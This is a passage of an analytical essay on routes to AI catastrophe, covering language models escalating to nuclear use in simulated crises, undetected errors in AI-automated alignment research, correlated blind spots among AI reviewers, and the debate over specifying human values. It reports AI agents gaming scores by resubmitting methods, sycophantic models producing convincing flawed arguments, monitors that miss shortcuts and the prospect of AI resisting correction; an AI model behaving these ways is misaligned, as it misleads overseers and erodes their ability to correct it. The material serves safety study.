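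Real systems have given far more warnings than the invented one. Hart and Goldwater report that officers held 78 conferences in 1979 to assess possible threats to North America, about one every five days. They escalated to a conference of more senior people four times between October 1979 and June 1980. Spread over the 18 months from January 1979, that is about one every 137 days. With the same invented chance of attack, each would have had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being a response to a real attack. One of the four concerned real missiles, which the Soviet Union had fired from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The sensors had correctly detected the launches, but one missile's possible flight path appeared to reach the United States.

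The second system also has to work. In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American missile, and President Yeltsin activated the device connecting him to his military advisers. Forden believes that Russian satellites, which were then watching the American missile fields around the clock, must have shown him that no large attack was coming. That reassurance may be harder to get now. In March 2025 the specialist blog *Russian strategic nuclear forces* reported that Russia seemed to be down to three warning satellites, and in December it described the satellite system as "not in good shape".

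### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders need advice on how to respond as well as warnings, and researchers have tested language models on such decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 turns. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and the game was simple.

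*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

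The models chose from 30 actions, described only in words. Payne gave each action a value for his own analysis, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting position, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear strikes began at 450 and threats of strategic strikes at 850. The table shows how often each model reached these levels. Each model led a side 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

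| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. When a model took a nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

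GPT-5.2 would have seemed cautious to a tester who saw only its open-ended games, in which its highest action typically reached 175 and it lost every time to the other models. In games with a deadline, its highest action typically reached 900, it used nuclear weapons every time, and it won 75% of the games.

Some of this came from the design of the game. Payne included random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell when this had happened. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through such an accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Those choices were already close to the top of the scale, but only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Under the scoring rules, every game also had a winner and a devastating nuclear strike could count as a knockout, so a player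 that cared only about winning had no reason to spare either country.

The instructions also mattered. They cast the models as leaders with set temperaments, one of them "unpredictable", and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might never return. Gemini's talk of using its unpredictability as a weapon may come as much from its assigned role as from its training. Because the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, Payne could not fully separate their effect from the story's, but he thinks the pattern is consistent enough to attribute to the deadlines.

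Other results look more like poor judgement. In one game Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", then predicted another threat. The other side had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, but escalated sharply in the same turn. The refusal to concede anything is harder to classify. It appeared in all three models and every scenario, so it could come from something common to the models' training or to the scenarios. Payne suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as fatal to their reputation. Running the same scenarios with a score that rewards the survival of both countries would help separate these explanations.

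Payne's game had no human players, so it can't show whether the models were more reckless than human leaders would have been under the same rules. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the scenario was worded. A game still differs from real advice, because a president can question an adviser, consult others and ignore them all. It differs even more from real command, which no government has publicly proposed to give to a language model. The games do show that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of its restraint in another.

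### A human check that remains on paper

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either joint statement. No inspectors check whether states keep these political commitments.

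The commitment from the three Western states covers the information behind a launch decision, while the one from Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. A leader who personally ordered a launch because a computer falsely reported an attack would therefore not violate the Biden-Xi commitment.

The Soviet Union went further towards automation in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system could start a retaliatory strike under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a bunker still had to launch the rockets that would send out the orders. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy when he learned how few people and how much automation stood between the signals and the launch.

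Current plans for AI mostly concern the steps before the decision. Payne writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies around the world are exploring AI for tasks such as finding patterns in intelligence and planning for contingencies. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. Governments keep the details of their warning systems secret, so outsiders can't tell how much those systems already use AI.

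A person with full authority can still be a weak check on machine errors, partly because there is so little time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes less. In Gates's account, Brzezinski estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. Blair argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching missiles during an attack instead of waiting for confirmation or for the first explosions. That option makes fast warnings more valuable and leaves less time to question them.

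Officers also need something to check the machine against. In June 1980 they could see the error because NORAD's processed messages disagreed with data that came straight from some of the sensors. An AI system that combined all the satellite and radar data into a single assessment might be more accurate on most days, but officers could no longer make that comparison unless they still saw the separate sources. A language model might also turn inconsistent signals into a fluent account, removing the oddities that made people suspicious in 1980. This is a prediction based on how such systems behave elsewhere, and there is no public record of it happening in a warning centre.

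Better machines can make people less careful. In an invented example, suppose a warning system gives one serious false alarm a year, and officers who are used to false alarms believe one in a thousand of them. They would be fooled about once in a thousand years. Now suppose an AI cuts the false alarms to one every ten years, but officers believe one in ten of them because the system is so rarely wrong. They would be fooled about once in a hundred years, ten times as often as before, even though there are a tenth as many false alarms.

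How much people defer to machines depends on their experience with AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public doing an easy task with nothing at stake, so we can't infer from the study how a trained officer would behave. But the results suggest that a short introduction to AI might make officers worse at checking it.

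Some safeguards against this are old. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the people who judge whether an attack is under way from those who decide how to respond. Applied to AI, that would rule out using one model both to assess an alarm and to recommend a response, since a single misreading would corrupt both. Another proposal is to take land-based missiles off high alert. A leader who can't launch within minutes has less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

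### Whether a nuclear war would be existential

If these checks failed, the result could be the worst disaster in history. It is much less certain that the harm would be unrecoverable, as the sixth assumption requires. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined part of this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025). They asked whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They could neither establish that this was possible by any of the three methods nor rule it out.

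Nuclear war looked the least likely of the three to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the lead researcher, explained in *Scientific American* that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. People are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the planet, but it would probably amount to less than the debris from the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

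That analysis concerns an AI that is trying to cause extinction. The RAND researchers concluded that such a system would need to have that aim, gain control of the necessary physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and avoid being stopped. A false alarm requires none of this, so it is a more plausible way for a war to begin. But the countries in an accidental war would follow their own war plans and aim at each other's forces and cities. They would probably use fewer weapons than in the attack RAND considered, and use them in ways less effective at causing extinction. If the deliberate attack would leave survivors, the accidental war almost certainly would too.

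Even if people survive a nuclear war, civilization may not recover. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine as smoke blocked the sunlight that crops need. That would leave about three billion, many times more than were alive when people first built cities. The war would be existential only if their descendants could never recover, for example because a lasting tyranny took hold or they could not rebuild knowledge and industry. RAND did not study whether survivors could recover. Societies have recovered from plagues and conventional wars, but much of the world around them was intact.

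## Undetected errors in automated safety research

The nuclear route to existential catastrophe is weakest at the last of the six assumptions, that the harm is unrecoverable. On another route, a later AI system causes the unrecoverable harm. Developers use today's AI systems to research how to make stronger ones safe. The research looks right but is wrong, and the developers rely on it to build a system they can't control. The earlier system, which has the capability gap, doesn't have to be powerful or deceptive, and people trust it only with research.

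This route depends partly on the older case for existential risk that Grace outlined, because the later system would have to be both very capable and badly misaligned. The earlier system's capability gap explains only why developers would build the later system while believing it was safe.

### A solution that only looks like one

John Wentworth's *The case against AI control research* (2025) argues that undetected errors in safety research are more likely to lead to disaster than deliberate deception by AI. AI control research tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned and working against their developers. In Wentworth's simplified picture, companies first build AI of roughly human ability and later build superintelligence. He thinks the earlier systems are unlikely to kill everyone themselves. In his view, their most important job is to solve the alignment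 problem for superintelligence, and the main danger is that they fail while their developers think they have succeeded.

Wentworth expects these systems to produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is flawed. He compares it to AI-made pictures of baby peacocks with fanned-out tails, which real chicks don't have. People who have never seen a peacock chick can't easily tell that the pictures are wrong. Similarly, nobody will be able to examine a real superintelligence before having to make it safe.

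Several obvious precautions could fail. A sycophantic AI, which tells people what they want to hear, may find clever arguments for the research team's favourite ideas. If the team asks it to criticise its own proposal or prove that it works, the AI may give subtly flawed arguments, because convincing these researchers is easier than solving the problem. Establishing that the AI isn't secretly plotting doesn't help either, since an honest AI can also be wrong.

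Wentworth calls this the median way that everybody dies, but he offers no data or estimate of its probability. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of AI control, replied that the post described the limitations of control reasonably well but did not justify giving it less than about 20% of safety research effort. Another commenter supposed that the risk from the earlier systems was 10% and the risk from superintelligence 99%. With those numbers, eliminating the first risk would raise humanity's chance of survival only from 0.9% to 1%. This supports Wentworth's argument, but the commenter concluded that both kinds of research deserved billions of dollars.

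### Abilities that are hard to train and check

Much safety research consists of writing code and running experiments, which AI systems now do well. Their judgement is more doubtful. Researchers have to judge whether a concept fits the problem. For example, a test in which a model repeats well-known facts may measure its memory rather than its honesty. Researchers also have to notice hidden assumptions. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI researcher that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The test relies on the model not knowing that it is being tested, but the file name gives this away.

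Researchers also have to know when a result will not carry over to stronger systems. Reading a model's written reasoning is a useful check today, but Wentworth imagines a future system whose reasoning is as long as the written records of a whole society. Nobody could read it all, and the words might reveal little about what the system would do, just as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty without reducing it.

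In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it to explain why such judgements are hard to automate. In "number go up" research, people check whether a measured quantity has improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. In what he calls normal science, they run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and they have to decide before they find out the answer. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are mostly conceptual, and so is some alignment research, including part of the work of judging from many experiments that a system is safe. Carlsmith considers humanity's record good in normal science and much weaker in conceptual research.

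The difference affects training as well as checking. Developers can reward a model for code that passes its tests or for a proof that a computer program verifies. But if experts often misjudge a model's work, rewarding what they approve of trains the model to convince them. Bowkis and colleagues call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks without clear criteria for success that people systematically misjudge. The errors that remain after this training tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

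Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 ways to make a system safe, and only 10 of them work. Reviewers accept 90% of the proposals that work and 5% of those that don't. They judge 95% of all the proposals correctly, but they accept 9 good ones and about 50 bad ones, so about 85% of the proposals they accept don't work. If the AI learns to please the reviewers and they start accepting 20% of the bad proposals, that share rises to about 96%.

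Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect that reviewers will find AI errors harder to spot than human ones. AI may make mistakes that no human would, there may be far more research to read, and the arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow.

Carlsmith thinks there is still "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Researchers can examine a model's internals and run experiments on it at computer speed, an advantage biologists and neuroscientists lack. If AI systems can do this experimental work reliably, developers can use them to study how well AI judgement generalises. For instance, they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems people can't check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good at alignment research as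 the best humans won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

### The same model with and without a score

Two studies from 2026 tested automated research directly, and both relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether teams of five AI agents could correct ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included flattery, deception, made-up claims, leaks of private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each team worked on one fault for up to 48 hours. The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared the results.

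Between three and five benchmarks measured each fault. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

so raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 counted as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks. If a method achieved 0.64 on one benchmark and 0.36 on another, its overall score was √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48. If it failed to improve one of them, it scored zero overall. The researchers also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

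For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the fault in conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents tried to improve only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise. A team using a single benchmark could therefore see the score rise and wrongly conclude that it had fixed the fault.

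For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the people couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so probably benefited from some luck. Starting new teams of agents from the human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

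They also tested a case closer to the one Wentworth fears, in which one model aligns a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples.

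These experiments barely test the abilities in Wentworth's argument, because people had already identified the faults and chosen how to measure them. Chen and colleagues note that automated researchers have no target when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The team also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. Each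 agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to processors for its experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They said the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the reviewers' own early approaches. But the agents abandoned these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

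The other agent tested a few internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". A safety assessor would make the same leap by looking for deception in six ways, finding none, and concluding that the system isn't deceptive.

The agents' own AI reviewer had identified this flaw. It never accepted a paper across fifteen rounds of revision, and many of its criticisms matched the human experts'. But it listed serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. So the model didn't act on the problem when doing the research, even though it could identify it when reviewing. Claude Mythos 5 similarly judged evidence about its target much better out of context than during its attack.

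The study covers only two papers, so it gives little evidence of how often agents would fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, but developers have since released stronger models.

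The study is limited as evidence for Wentworth's argument mainly because the failures were obvious. It supports the first of the six assumptions, that the gap is genuine, but the reviewers caught the errors, which counts against the fifth. However, these reviewers were unusually well prepared because they had spent months on the same questions. Nobody will have that advantage if AI systems work on a problem that no human has solved.

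The two studies differed in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but their results fit Carlsmith's account. The same model produced useful methods when it had a score to improve and made poor decisions when it had to judge what would count as an answer.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Developers could ask several AI systems to check each piece of research. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all miss the same errors, 20% get through.

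Most panels would fall somewhere in between. The next table assumes that some of each reviewer's misses are errors nobody on the panel can detect, and that the rest are independent.

| Share of each reviewer's misses that the whole panel shares | Errors that get past 1 reviewer | Past 3 reviewers | Past 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| A tenth | 20% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
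| Half | 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If reviewers have even a tenth of their misses in common, more than three times as many errors get past a panel of three as when their misses are independent. In that case, enlarging the panel to ten makes little difference.

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose among the wrong options at random. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their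 companies and designs differed.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option can be especially tempting. The measure also doesn't show how often two models are wrong at the same time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also reflects this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

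similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a score of 1 means they agree completely. Different wrong answers count as disagreement. The calculation uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree 0.9² + 0.1²/3 = 81.3% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. They must then both be wrong on at least 5% of the questions, compared with 1% for two independent models.

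Goel and colleagues found that models became more similar in this sense as they became more capable. They also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the mark it tended to get, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain part of this, since accurate models would resemble an accurate judge, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for it. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% against 41%.

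Both studies used questions with known answers and models that are now old, so they don't show how often today's models would overlook the same flaw in a research paper. In the experiments with unpublished papers, an AI reviewer running on the same model as the author still found serious faults. But it was more lenient than the human experts, usually recommending a weak rejection for papers the experts rejected outright.

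Chen and colleagues also used Opus 4.8 to check the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts and to confirm suspected cheating. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. If Opus 4.8 consistently fails to recognize some other shortcut, the count would not include it.

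Evidence can be correlated too. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that assume the same theory of how language models acquire a persona. Each paper could report its own uncertainty carefully and honestly, but anyone who combined them as independent evidence would be far too confident.

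### Whether people would notice in time

Human researchers make undetected errors too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, though they had no good evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that experts can be wrong together and that science can recover, as it did through the Michelson-Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. AI research therefore adds to the danger only if it is worse than human research at the same task or leaves less time for correction. No study has compared how many undetected errors human and AI researchers leave in safety assessments. Doing without AI help is also risky. Carlsmith fears that human researchers alone would be too slow if AI were speeding up the development of more capable systems.

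A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested testing the AI researchers on problems whose answers are easy to verify. If the AIs were solving old puzzles in physics and biology, people would have some reason to trust their work on alignment. Wentworth answered that the same systems could make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment. In the 2026 studies, Opus 4.8 did well on measurable tasks and poorly on open questions, which is consistent with his answer. But much alignment work can be tested. Chen and colleagues, for example, tried the methods on an unseen benchmark and on larger models. Repeating the work also helps expose errors that vary from one attempt to the next, though not consistent ones.

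If reviewers notice that the research is bad and discard it, developers at least know they don't yet have a solution. Bowkis and colleagues treat this as a separate, less deceptive kind of failure. Developers could then wait, if competition allows. Another commenter on Wentworth's post thought AI systems might produce convincing evidence of the risks of racing to superintelligence, which could persuade people to be more careful.

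Better models may also close the gap. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a response to Wentworth's post, suggests that capability and alignment researchers share an interest in reducing slop. A commenter on the response argued that more powerful AI, if aligned, helps everyone make fewer mistakes. Carlsmith expects strong commercial pressure to improve AI judgement, because companies also want good business strategies and new medicines.

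Carlsmith worries that AI systems may acquire good judgement in these areas only after they have become much more powerful, when scheming is a greater danger. Chen and colleagues expect that the harder alignment failures may appear only during days of continuous work, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could then keep improving but still fall behind capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that this difference in feedback may be permanent, because developers can ultimately measure capability by results such as revenue but must judge alignment themselves.

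### An error that outlasts testing

This route ends in an existential catastrophe only if the error survives testing and the first serious failure it causes is irreversible. Staged deployment would probably miss a flaw that appears only in situations nobody can test in advance, or only when the system is strong enough to get away with misbehaving.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain in which each generation of AI helps to assess the next. If each assessment independently had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of missing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one miss over ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real chance could be higher if a flawed generation assesses its successor badly, or lower if developers learn from each miss.

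So far, researchers have been able to learn from their mistakes. Audits made an important error when they missed the severity of Claude Mythos 5's misalignment, but the model did not prevent anyone from correcting it.

Carlsmith points out that a failed attempt to make AI more capable usually wastes time and money, but developers can try again. If an error in a safety assessment leads to catastrophe, they may have no second attempt. No AI system has yet been able to resist correction well enough to prevent a second attempt, so this possibility rests on argument. It depends on how much capability increases between generations. If the steps are small, a flawed system will probably misbehave while people can still switch it off. After a large step, the first serious failure could come from a system that they can't switch off.

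## Gaps that closed: understanding human wishes, and carrying out cyberattacks

For most of the history of computing, machines could not work out what people meant by an ordinary request, and many people feared what a powerful machine with that limitation might do. Until April 2026, no AI model had completed one long simulated attack on a company's network, which made the models of the time look safer. Both gaps have since mostly or entirely closed, so neither met the second of the six assumptions, that the gap lasts. Their closing had very different effects on the arguments that had relied on them.

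### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), retold the old story of the literal-minded genie with a machine called the Outcome Pump. (Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which studies the risks of superintelligence.) In the story, a man's mother is inside a burning building, and he can't go in because he uses a wheelchair. But he has a device that resets time with a probability that depends on what has just happened. The final chance of any outcome is therefore proportional to

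(its original chance) × (the chance that the device does not reset time).

The device doesn't understand English. The man shows it a photograph of his mother and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how this happens.

| Outcome | Chance without the pump | Chance that the pump lets it stand | Chance with the pump |
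|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 89.9% | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| A rescuer carries her to the street | 10% | 1 in a million | 9% |
| An explosion throws her much further | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

A rescue was originally a hundred times more likely than an explosion, but because the man asked only for distance, the pump makes the explosion ten times more likely than the rescue.

He could forbid explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. The device also has an emergency button for users who regret a wish, and its makers set the device to avoid any future in which someone presses it. A burning beam kills the man before he can reach the button.

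Yudkowsky explains that people judge a plan by many values they never mention. The man also cares about his mother's health and state of mind, and to some extent about the family dog. He doesn't think to say so because no human rescuer would consider blowing up the building. A machine that searches every possible plan will evaluate that one too, so anything the man leaves out may be lost. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

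The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave similar examples in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one with the goal of making them happy might put electrodes in their brains. Bostrom added that such a system could know that nobody meant this. It would still pursue the goal in its code, and would consider what its programmers meant only where that was useful, for example to avoid making them suspicious.

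### Knowing without caring

Suppose an operator tells a system to prevent overloads on a power grid, and it cuts off a city. The system may not have known that the operator wanted the city to keep its power. It may have known, but had a written objective that counted only overloads. Or the objective may have been right, but training had given the system some other aim, as happened to the CoinRun agent. A better understanding of people would help only in the first case.

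Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) why a very intelligent machine might not do what people meant. He imagined programmers who write a goal into a simple early version, which then improves itself. They have to write the goal before the machine can understand them, and the machine keeps acting on any mistake in the goal even after it has learned what they meant. They can't tell the early version to become friendly once it is clever enough, because they would have to put that instruction into code too, and the machine could not yet interpret it as they intended.

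Matthew Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that the machine in Bensinger's essay faithfully pursues the objective in its code but doesn't care about the intention behind it.

### The dispute over GPT-4

Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had shown part of the alignment problem to be easier than MIRI expected. That part was what MIRI called value identification, which means producing a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. He accepted that MIRI never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

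Understanding alone doesn't provide such a function, because a system that understands human values might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4, however, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended. Barnett expected that a later model would soon answer questions about almost any outcome roughly as well as an average person. People could then use those answers as the objective for another system, though they would still have to make that system care about it.

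Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because it determines how much has to be put into the machine's preferences. Putting something into a machine's preferences is a separate problem from getting it into its predictions. It is also harder, and it becomes more dangerous when there is more to put in.

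To illustrate their disagreement, suppose that writing out a person's values in full takes a million bits of information (an invented figure). If a machine already has a million concepts and one of them matches those values, 20 bits are enough to pick it out, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A commenter summarised Barnett's position in this way, as a short piece of code that tells the machine to ask GPT what is good, and Barnett agreed.

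One reader replied that an instruction to dial a random number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Another objected that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the machine and know less about its situation, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge.

A short instruction is useful only if it picks out the right concept. "What is good for people" and "what people would approve of" are similar, and most examples in a training set would fit both. One commenter therefore thought the important question was which goal would be simplest to learn, given everything the machine already knew. The CoinRun experiments raised the same difficulty with a much simpler pair of goals.

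Even a good judge can fail when a powerful system searches for whatever the judge rates highest. Barnett mentions this problem, called edge instantiation, only in passing. A judge that mistook one harmful plan in 10,000 for an excellent one would be better than most people, but a system that searched through a million harmful plans would still find about 100 that the judge rated excellent. The robots that Tien and colleagues trained on a learned reward failed similarly. This objection applies less to today's chatbots, which mostly carry out requests without searching for extreme ways to score well.

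One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 didn't already have the preferences it predicts, since nobody had good evidence about its inner motives. Vojta Kovarik thought current models did care about people's preferences, and that the hard part was making powerful systems care robustly. He would become more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

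### What the older texts say

Bostrom and Bensinger make clear that MIRI's side did not expect a superintelligence to misunderstand people. In the 2017 version of its research agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI says that working out the intended goals is not enough, because developers must also make the system pursue them. It points out that people know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway.

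Barnett's narrower claim, that MIRI also considered it hard to specify the goal, has good support too. The same agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for a simple task, and proposes that machines learn them from data. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used as an example the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He blamed the flood first on an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said that the critical work was both to learn the right objective and to connect the system to it properly.

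Yudkowsky's essay is harder to classify. In May 2024 he added a note complaining that people had misrepresented it. He wrote that the story isn't literally about an AI and that its point is how much information human values contain. The plot fits this account, because the pump fails by pursuing the wrong goal. A pump that understood the man perfectly would fail in the same way if it still maximised distance. But the essay also calls the pump a genie and discusses genies of greater power and intelligence. One reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI.

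Other people certainly read the old argument as a warning about machines without common sense. *Value is complex and fragile*, a retelling from 2012, recommends the Outcome Pump as a picture of advanced AI. It says that a mind that did not evolve with ours "won't share our common sense" and wouldn't know what not to do. People who remember the argument this way did not invent that reading, though it isn't the best reading of the original.

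MIRI's researchers also made a wrong forecast. Barnett quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's who admitted that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. A critic took this as evidence that they had expected machines to understand human concepts too late for this to help with alignment. A defender answered that misjudging when machines would master language is different from having thought that such mastery would solve much of the alignment problem.

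Barnett is therefore right that specifying the goal was part of the older argument and that language models have made it look easier, but this doesn't show that alignment as a whole is much easier. That depends on whether developers can use a model's readable judgements to shape what a powerful system pursues, and the old texts can't settle this.

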